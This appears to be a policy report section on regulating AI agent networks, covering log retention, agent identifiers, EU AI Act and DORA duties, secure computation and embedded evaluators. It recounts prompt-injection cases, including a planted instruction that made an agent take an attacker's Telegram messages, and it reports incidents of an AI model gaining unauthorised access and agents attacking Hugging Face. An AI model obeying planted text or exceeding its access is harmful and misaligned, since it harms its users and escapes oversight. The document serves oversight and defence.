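Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the six models the rule applies to so far.

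Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI agreed that it needs some context over time to detect risks, but proposed to get it without holding the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the problem's type and severity.

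Anthropic announced a similar plan in September, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the plan, a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any warnings straight to the customer. Anthropic discussed the design with every American global systemically important bank, among others. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 for their internal business with zero retention.

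These systems will probably catch more misuse than checking each request separately and discarding it. But they give a regulator less reason to ask developers for logs, because the customer has the text. Neither announcement describes matching a customer's records to those of another company whose agents it dealt with. Without such matching, nobody could follow the planted sentence through the three companies in the parts purchase.

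### Use that developers can't see

When a cloud company resells a model, who holds the records depends on the cloud company. Amazon handles the data when a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it when the customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry. Google offers both arrangements. A regulator that asked Anthropic for its cloud customers' records would get only some of them, even though the model is the same.

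A developer that offers a model for download normally gets no data back from the people who run it, and may not know who they are.

Some agents also combine models from several developers. If the purchasing agent used one model to read product listings and another to write orders, one developer would receive the planted sentence and the other would produce the order. Chan and colleagues add that each component may seem too minor for its supplier to monitor. Outside tools create another gap because, under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, data that an agent sends to another company's tool falls under the tool provider's policies.

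The amount of activity each of these gaps hides is hard to estimate. The two companies' retention terms don't give the share of traffic under each arrangement. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought that companies offering models or agents as a service probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only that way. They gave no figure, and their reasoning is weaker for agents that do simple jobs, such as making payments, because these may work well on a downloaded model.

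### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to see more of what agents do.

An agent identifier shows that an agent is taking part in an exchange. It can be as simple as an extra line in a request to a website. Its designers have to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it names a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The identifier can come with an agent card, which might list the agent's tools, its permissions, and the companies responsible for it. That card would contain much of the permission record that a regulator needs to bound worst-case harm.

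Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. It doesn't require anyone to store the conversations, so it is compatible with zero retention. But it can catch only what software can detect immediately, and it may leave few records for an investigator to read afterwards.

Activity logs serve that later purpose, and both deployers and tool providers can keep them. They may need to keep the logs after the agent stops running, because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory and continue from there.

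Chan and colleagues use "deployer" only for a company that offers a model or agent as a service, so someone who downloads a model and runs it privately has no deployer in their sense. They suggest reaching such agents through cloud and tool providers. Cloud providers could identify very large deployments by the computing power they use and ask for proof that the customer has put measures like these in place. Tool providers could refuse to serve agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source.

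Tool providers are the more promising of the two for limiting harm. The payment agent might run on a single rented server that no cloud provider would notice, but it still needs a bank to move money. However, an agent can avoid the bank's official connection for software and use its website as a person would. Reid and colleagues warn that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

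Both routes also carry political risks. Chan and colleagues point out that a handful of companies provide most cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If important tools accept only certified agents, users may have to choose from a few large suppliers. As one remedy, they suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools.

### What companies have built since 2024

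Workable technical standards now exist for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent identify itself in its web requests, and decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a central authority. A verifiable credential, a signed statement that anyone can check, can link the identifier to a company.

No widely trusted organisation issues these credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem until the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. A company that runs an agent platform can vouch for its own agents but has no incentive to vouch for anyone else's, and self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might rely on it. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem, but they don't suit long-running agents.

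An identifier is of little use unless it can be traced to a person or company. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, roughly one for every 88 agents.

Tools for tracing a task have improved mainly within companies. Anthropic is testing a feature that exports records of Claude's activity to a service the customer chooses. The records use OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording each step a piece of software takes. Two companies could in principle send their records to the same service, but they would also have to label the steps of a shared task the same way.

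### Where a full record is possible

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents have.

| Setting | Example | Can anyone compile a full record? |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | An insurer's claims department | Yes, if it logs every step |
| Several organisations agree on rules | An online marketplace | Only if the agreement covers records and identities |
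| The open internet | Agents that find each other through public websites | No |

A single organisation can log every action and handover and give each running copy of an agent its own identity. AIUC-1, an industry standard for AI agents, requires such logs. Even so, if several people's agents act through one shared account, the log may not show whose instructions an agent was following. And some harm results from many actions that were each reasonable, so there is no decisive step to find.

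When several organisations are involved, each holds part of the record. To join the parts, they need a common way to identify their agents and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation also sign the record of what its own agents did. Signing commits the organisation to one version of events, which others can compare with their own, though it doesn't prove that the version is true.

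On the open internet, no authority can make anyone keep records or use an identifier. Companies can do so voluntarily, but someone planning a theft has strong reason not to.

An agent can also move from one setting to another without its deployer knowing. The security firm Zenity Labs planted an instruction that made an agent built on OpenClaw open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. If that agent belonged to a marketplace, the marketplace's shared log would not include any of the new conversation.

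For now, a full record seems possible for much business use. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that the companies they consulted mostly used agents for internal work or for narrow tasks such as answering customers' questions, and rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Consumers' personal agents are less contained, and some have begun to appear as customers of companies' services.

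### Should developers collect more?

Knowledge of the risks, like the records, is scattered across companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a business using the model may never hear about those weaknesses. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk. Companies may also make choices that are reasonable separately but dangerous in combination.

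One option is to require developers to collect more records. There are few developers, and the paper suggests that only staff at major AI companies may have the expertise to analyse system-wide risks. A developer with good records could notice the same attack on many customers. It could also tell a regulator which of its direct customers depend on a faulty model, which would help the regulator assess common exposures.

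But longer retention would not capture what downloaded models do, and it would capture only part of the activity of an agent that uses several developers' models. It would also mean storing a great deal of private text. The extra logs would help little in setting a worst-case bound, which depends mainly on permission records.

The alternative is to put the main duty on deployers and tool providers. A deployer can find out whom its agent may contact, and a tool provider receives every request to its tool, whichever model wrote it. Together they can describe both ends of a connection, and they can enforce hard limits on what an agent does there.

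There are far more of these companies, though, and one that reports nothing can loosen the bound for many others. Many are small and know less about AI than the developers do. They also have a reason to limit their monitoring. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that thorough monitoring creates evidence of a company's own failures, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance.

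Deployers can use contracts to get some of what developers know. British financial firms, for example, must ensure that their outsourcing providers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data. According to the paper, AI suppliers will probably resist such terms because agents' actions are so unpredictable. A government could regulate the suppliers directly, but many are foreign, their own governments may object, and each country may impose different rules.

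Deployers and tool providers are the better choice for a worst-case bound, provided that the duty starts with those whose agents or tools can do serious damage. In the parts purchase, the regulator would go first to the payment company and its bank. They can establish how much the agent can send, who can instruct it and which model it runs on, none of which the model's developer knows. The developer could help most by publicly announcing any fault it finds in the model, because it has no list of the people who downloaded it.

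## What does the law require to be logged and reported?

A regulator trying to bound the harm in the parts purchase would start with the payment company and its bank, but it can demand only the information it is legally entitled to. It most needs to know which agents can reach which others, and it couldn't learn this from any of the main rules in the EU or the United States. The EU will require some companies to keep logs, and American states require reports of very serious incidents. The closest thing to a record of these connections is a register of technology contracts that European financial firms file for another purpose.

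### The AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The purchasing, sales and payment agents would probably fall outside these categories, so the Act wouldn't require any of the three companies to keep a log. The Act would cover an agent that assesses people's loan applications.

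The Act's "provider" is whoever puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan agent on another company's model is therefore both the agent's provider and its deployer.

Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must capture events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

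Article 12 has no separate rule for agents. One provider might decide that messages from outside agents are relevant to risk and log every sender. Another might log only its own agent's decisions, and both could plausibly say they had complied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12. It says the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. A log of every handover would show a regulator some of the connections it needs to see, but only those already used.

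### Logs that nobody has to keep

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. That is much longer than developers usually keep conversations, and longer than OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done.

Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, a phrase that also appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Suppose a software firm sells a loan agent to a bank, and the agent runs on a third company's platform, which stores the logs and deletes them after 30 days. If neither the software firm nor the bank can change that setting, each can argue that the logs were never under its control. The platform company is neither provider nor deployer, so these articles don't apply to it. The articles don't require the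 bank to negotiate for the logs in its contract, though a regulator might reply that it could have.

A similar gap exists between companies. If the loan agent gets information from another firm's agent that isn't high-risk, the bank has to keep a record of the exchange, but the other firm doesn't have to keep any records.

Keeping a log is also different from sending it to anyone:

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | What reaches a regulator |
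|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events | Provider | Nothing |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | Logs, if an authority asks |
| Report serious incidents | Provider, and any deployer that finds one | An account of the incident |

No authority routinely receives logs, so none can combine them before suspecting a particular company and requesting its records. This makes it hard to detect harm caused by a chain of agents when each agent's records look ordinary.

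### When the duties start

These logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days earlier. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only once it significantly changes the system's design. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore launch a loan agent in November 2027 and lawfully run it for years without keeping these logs. Companies often update agents, and moving one to a new model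 might count as a significant change, but the regulation is unclear on this.

For some systems, the same regulation lets the Commission's AI Office demand information, inspect premises in the EU and order a company to retain any data the office needs to check compliance. A company that ignores a binding demand faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office can also send a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

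A retention order could fill some of the gaps in the logs if the office acts before the company deletes anything. But these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. They would cover an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, but not one that a supplier built on OpenAI's model.

### Incident reports and duties on models

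Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead of a national authority.

An incident report can reveal a link between two agents only after the link has harmed someone, and Nugteren observed that some reports don't reveal it even then.

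Developers of general-purpose models have other duties, whatever their customers use the models for. They must document the models and explain their capabilities and limits to companies that build on them. For the most capable models, they must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. National Law Review notes that the July amendment didn't delay these duties. Deployers therefore learn some of what developers know about a model's weaknesses, but developers don't have to find out which agents run on their models or what those agents can reach.

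The office has begun using its powers over developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent both companies requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

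Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that it is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an experimental model. If that exemption applies, the Act would not have covered the best-documented agent network so far while that network was forming.

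### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers injuries or deaths from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially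 increases catastrophic risk.

A diverted invoice falls far below these thresholds. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, would probably meet them only if it counted as deception of the developer, and lawyers could argue at length about whether it did.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Neither law requires deployers to report anything, and neither requires anyone to submit logs or permission records. Even from reading every report, state officials would learn almost nothing about who had connected the largest developers' models to what, though they would learn a good deal about the developers themselves.

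Congress is considering three broader proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

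The liability rule might do the most to limit harm across agent networks, because a developer that expected to pay for that harm would want to know what its customers' agents could do. Approval before release does less, because the regulator examines a model before customers have connected it to anything.

### DORA's register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It is the closest working model for an agent register because it requires thousands of companies to report their dependencies in one format and has someone combine the reports.

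Each firm keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The European Commission fixed the format in 2024. These are the main entries:

| Subject | What the firm enters |
|---|---|
| Contract | Reference number, dates, yearly cost |
| Supplier | Name, identifier, country, parent company |
| Use | Type of service, the business function it supports, and whether that function is critical or important |
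| Data | Where the supplier stores data, and how sensitive the data are |
| Replacement | How hard it would be to switch supplier, and whether an exit plan exists |
| Supply chain | Important subcontractors, ranked by their distance from the firm |

The supply chain entries can reveal a dependence that no single firm would notice. Take three invented banks:

| Bank | Function | Direct supplier | Supplier's own supplier |
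|---|---|---|---|
| P | Payments | Software firm V | Developer M |
| Q | Loan decisions | Software firm W | Developer M |
| R | Fraud checks | Cloud company X | Developer M |

The last column lets a supervisor see that a fault in M's model could disrupt all three banks. If the register listed only direct suppliers, the banks would seem to have no supplier in common. But firms have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions, so M might not appear in Q's entry if Q used its agent just to draft marketing letters.

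### How supervisors used the first registers

National authorities had to send the first registers to the three EU financial supervisors by 30 April 2025, under the schedule in *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024) from ESMA, the securities markets authority and one of the three. The supervisors then looked for suppliers whose failure would do the most damage, considering how many important functions each supported and how easily firms could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) adds that suppliers could contest the assessment before the final decision.

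In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 critical suppliers. The National Technology News article *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM among them. A lead overseer can now demand information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations.

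OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). One official said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme, but nobody gave a timetable.

Designation has limits too. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, points out that some arguably critical suppliers have not been designated, and that supervisors may be able to oversee a supplier's subcontractors only by checking how the supplier manages them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers also doubt how much control European supervisors will have over American cloud companies.

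### The trouble with the data

The supervisors ran a trial in 2024 with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The registers list contracts, which firms sign and pay for and should be able to find, so a firm asked to list every agent and everything each one can reach would probably do worse at first.

Many of these errors can be fixed. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* requires each filing firm to have a valid legal entity identifier and use a fixed file format. For the 2026 filings, the bank also made its error messages more specific and changed its website to show several errors at once, so that firms wouldn't have to resubmit repeatedly. Automatic checks can find a missing date or an invalid identifier, but not a contract that a firm forgot to list. That omission is more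 dangerous for a worst-case bound because it leaves out a connection.

DORA's incident reports have a similar weakness. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), which implies that the rules cover about 19,000 firms. The law firm Pillsbury notes that outside suppliers played a part in nearly a third of these incidents, but also that reporting practices vary across the EU. A country with few reports may therefore just have firms that report a smaller share of their incidents.

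### What the register would miss

The register lists firms' technology contracts, so it does not show which agents can reach which others. For example, a bank's purchasing agent might find a seller's agent in an online marketplace. If the bank has no technology contract with the seller, the seller won't appear in the register, even though its agent can send the bank's agent a planted instruction.

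Another problem is that the 2026 filings described contracts as they stood on 31 December 2025. A snapshot from one date is often good enough for a cloud contract that lasts for years, but an agent can gain a new permission within hours.

The register can reveal when firms depend on the same model, which a map of connections between agents would miss. It also shows that a regulator can get useful information without collecting logs. Supervisors could extend the register by also asking each firm for its agents' permission records. This would be far easier than starting a register for every company that runs agents, because these firms already have identifiers and a legal duty to file.

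It would also take time. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, and the first designations came almost three years later. But supervisors can question banks before a new register exists. In October, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that banking regulators were already questioning banks about their agents. The answers can help a supervisor understand one bank, but supervisors can combine answers across banks only if they all ask the same questions and use the same identifiers.

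### Could technical standards supply a common format?

The most likely common format for the AI Act's logs is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that European standards bodies have taken up for the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now also ask those bodies for unified standards covering both the AI Act and older product laws. A standard could settle questions that Article 12 leaves open, for instance by requiring the log to identify every outside agent that sent a message.

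Companies can join their logs using existing web standards. OpenTelemetry, a format Anthropic is testing for exporting Claude's activity, has fields for an agent's identifier and the tools it calls. Under a related standard called Trace Context, the software that starts a task gives it a random 32-character number and passes the number on with each request. If all three companies in the parts purchase recorded that number, an investigator could search for it and see that the sales agent read the product listing, wrote the invoice and sent it on.

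The method fails if the sales agent read the listing a week earlier and kept the planted sentence in its memory, because it did so during a different task, which had a different number. Companies also often discard numbers from outside, since anyone could have made them up.

Permission records have no equally established format. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google launched in 2025, gives each agent a public "agent card" so that other agents can find and use it. The card lists the agent's web address, its skills and how callers must prove who they are. It doesn't have to list whom the agent may contact, what it reads or how much money it can send. NIST, the US standards agency, began work in early 2026 on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and prove what they may do. That work could eventually give a regulator reliable names for agents and a standard way to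 describe their permissions, but a company would still need a reason to send the regulator the record.

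## What would disclosure cost, and can the cost be reduced?

Companies have reasons, some of them good, not to send a regulator their agents' records. Privacy is probably the strongest.

### Privacy

Suppose a woman's personal agent reads her email, books her medical appointments, pays her rent and drafts letters to her divorce lawyer. A full log of its work would be a detailed record of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of what people do, information about an agent may be "tantamount to" information about its user. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. A government that collected the logs in one place could search them for reasons unrelated to safety.

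Permission records are less intrusive because they contain no conversations. But a list of contacts that includes a cancer clinic and a divorce lawyer still reveals a lot about a person's private life.

A regulator could avoid most of this problem by asking consumers for nothing and treating every personal agent as an untrusted outsider, like a web page that anyone can edit. The bound would still hold, because the regulator already assumes that outsiders may send anything. This works as long as personal agents can't do serious damage themselves, and the risk is limited because most can spend only their owner's money. Chan and colleagues also suggest that business uses may deserve more scrutiny than personal ones.

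An investigator will sometimes need logs anyway. Chan and colleagues propose limiting both how many records the investigator sees and how much detail they contain. A request for records that identify someone might need a compelling reason and an independent adjudicator's approval. They cite the American derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their accounts at different brokers.

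### Trade secrets and security

A company's connections can reveal its plans. If a carmaker's purchasing agent gains permission to contact three battery suppliers, a rival that sees the record can guess what the carmaker is about to build.

Financial firms have made the same complaint for years. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) explains that these firms rely on secrecy because they have rarely been able to patent their business methods. Forcing a firm to publish those methods would discourage it from inventing new ones. The argument is weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, which banks already file, but those reports can leak.

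A leak would also help criminals. The regulator's search for reachable paths produces a list of routes from public text to damaging actions, which is what an attacker wants. In the eight-agent illustration, a thief with the pooled records would know that text planted where agent 1 would read it could reach the payment agent. Without the records, the thief would have to find that route by trial and error.

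Even defenders often can't see such routes now. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe approval screens that show each agent's tools separately but never the whole sequence a task will set off. They also scored 16 sets of security guidance and found that data leakage was the second least covered of nine kinds of threat. A pooled register would let defenders see these routes, but it would also reveal them to anyone who stole it.

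Whoever holds the register should expect attacks. METR (2026), which holds confidential information about several AI developers, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. A national register of agents would be a much more valuable target. The regulator could reduce the risk by storing each industry's records separately and by getting companies to close the worst paths quickly, since attackers would gain little from learning about paths that were already closed.

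### The burden of filing

Nobody seems to have measured the cost of filing permission records. Software that generates the records from an agent's code would save work, but someone would still have to check them. In the trial of the EU's register of technology contracts, most filings failed at least one check, even though they came from financial firms, which have compliance departments. A shop with four employees and one ordering agent has no such department. Chan and colleagues suggest that rules might apply only to businesses above a certain size.

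The bound can still hold if small companies are exempt from filing. The regulator can treat a small shop's agent as an outsider, as it would a consumer's agent, provided that the agent can't do much damage and that other companies report which senders their agents accept. However, agents that take orders from the shop would then count as reading untrusted text. A large company might refuse to deal with unregistered agents to avoid having to report this, and the shop would then have to file anyway or lose the business.

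### Adding up secret numbers

Cryptography offers a way to avoid the register. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another or to anyone else. Abbe and colleagues proposed using it for financial risk, and their simplest method adds up the parties' secret numbers.

Suppose three payment companies run agents that can send at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 million euros a day to new accounts without a person's approval. The regulator needs the total to set its bound. The companies know only that each limit is between 0 and 1 million. They proceed as follows:

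1. Each company privately gives each of the others a random number between 0 and 3.
2. Each company takes its own limit, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts the ones it gave away.
3. Each company publishes the result, and anyone can add the three results together.

The arithmetic wraps around at 3, as a clock wraps around at 12, so −2 becomes 1. With the random numbers that Abbe and colleagues use in their example, the calculation looks like this:

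| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret limit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Random numbers received | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 2.1 and 2.3 |
| Random numbers given away | 1.4 and 2.1 | 1.1 and 2.3 | 0.3 and 2.9 |
| Published number | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The published numbers add up to 3.6, which wraps around to 0.6, the true total. Every random number cancels out because one company adds it and another subtracts it. Nobody can work out Company 1's secret limit from its published 1.0 alone, since the random numbers could have turned any limit into 1.0.

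If three companies take part, two of them can still work out the third's limit by sharing what they know and subtracting their own limits from the total. With 1,000 companies, 999 would have to collude to do that. Abbe and colleagues say the method is extremely fast even with several thousand participants.

The same method could measure common exposures. Each company would enter how many of its agents run on each model, and the totals would show how many agents depend on each model without revealing any company's supplier.

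### Could companies compute reachable paths in secret?

A total can't show how harm spreads from one company to another. *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2023) extends secure computation to a general class of financial network models. Its method produces the network statistics needed for a stress test without any institution revealing its data, even to a central authority. If that works for chains of unpaid debts, it should also work for reachable paths, which involve only yes-or-no answers.

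*MPC meets SNA* (2017) proposes using secure computation to study sensitive social networks whose data are in separate hands, though it presents this as a vision. For agents, the computation might run as follows:

1. Give every agent a hidden mark, which is 1 if the agent reads untrusted material and 0 if it doesn't.
2. For every pair of agents, check whether the first has a 1 and can write to the second. If so, change the second agent's mark to 1.
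3. Repeat the second step often enough to follow the longest possible chain.
4. Reveal the marks of the agents that can do serious damage, and no others.

In the eight-agent illustration, the regulator would learn that text from the web can reach the payment agent but not the agent that changes live software. It would learn nothing else about how the agents are connected.

The main difficulty is the amount of computing. An ordinary search skips connections that don't exist and stops when it finds nothing new, but a simple secret search can't do either without revealing information. Eight agents have 56 possible connections and need up to seven rounds, or 392 checks. 10,000 agents would need about a trillion checks, and each check takes far longer on hidden data. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that secure computation can handle any yes-or-no calculation in theory, but general methods may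 be too slow in practice. Sorting the agents into 500 groups, with identical permissions within each group, would reduce the number to about 125 million, which seems more manageable.

The secrecy can also hinder the regulator. If the payment agent is reachable, the regulator learns that there is a problem but not which companies to call. It would need a second step that names only the companies on the dangerous path. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, study the similar problem, in counterterrorism and disease control, of finding a targeted group in a network while protecting everyone else's privacy.

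### Secret inputs can still be false

Secure computation does not stop companies from lying. If company 3 enters 0 instead of 0.3, the total is 0.3 million euros, half the real figure, and nobody can tell from the published numbers. Abbe and colleagues say regulators would still need random inspections and severe penalties, but argue that companies would have little reason to lie once their secrets were safe.

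That seems too optimistic for agents. A company may hide a dangerous permission because it expects the regulator to make it give the permission up, whether or not competitors find out. The lie is also harder to catch because no official sees the entry and questions it.

The computation could compare what the companies at the two ends of each connection report and reveal only the mismatches. That would catch a company that left out a connection its counterpart declared, but not a shared web page that neither company mentioned.

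### Why added noise doesn't suit a worst case

A correct total can also reveal secrets. If the companies' total rises from 0.6 million euros in May to 0.9 million in June, and the only change is that one company joined, anyone can work out that the new company's limit is 0.3 million. Task warns in *Privacy-preserving social network analysis* that removing names, or even publishing only totals, may not protect the people in a network.

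Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to each published result. Rutter, Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices*, use a version that protects single connections. In its standard form, for any set of possible results,

P(result with the connection) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Someone who sees the result can't learn much about whether any particular connection exists.

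This works well for averages. Suppose 10,000 agents have 50,000 connections, an average of five each. At ε = 0.5, the usual method changes the connection count by about 2, so the average changes by only about 0.0002.

A worst case may depend on one connection, though, so noise that barely affected the average can make a worst-case answer unreliable. In the eight-agent illustration, planted text can't reach the live software, but it could if agent 3 were able to write to agent 4. A differentially private answer has to be almost as likely to be "reachable" in one case as in the other. At ε = 0.5, an answer that is equally reliable in both cases can be right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

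Chan and colleagues suggest differentially private summaries as one way to share information from agents' logs. These summaries would suit public statistics, such as the average number of outside agents a company's agent can contact. But a regulator setting a worst-case bound needs exact figures, which it can keep confidential.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Another option is to leave the records where they are and send people to read them. Bank supervisors already do this, some from inside the largest banks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited them as a precedent for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies.

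Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their findings. But it can require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

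Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can tell whether they are taking those findings on trust.

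OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
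| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

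OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR isn't a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, which can end its access at any time. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank can't end its supervisor's access and the supervisor can take away the bank's licence.

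### What an inspector at one company can't see

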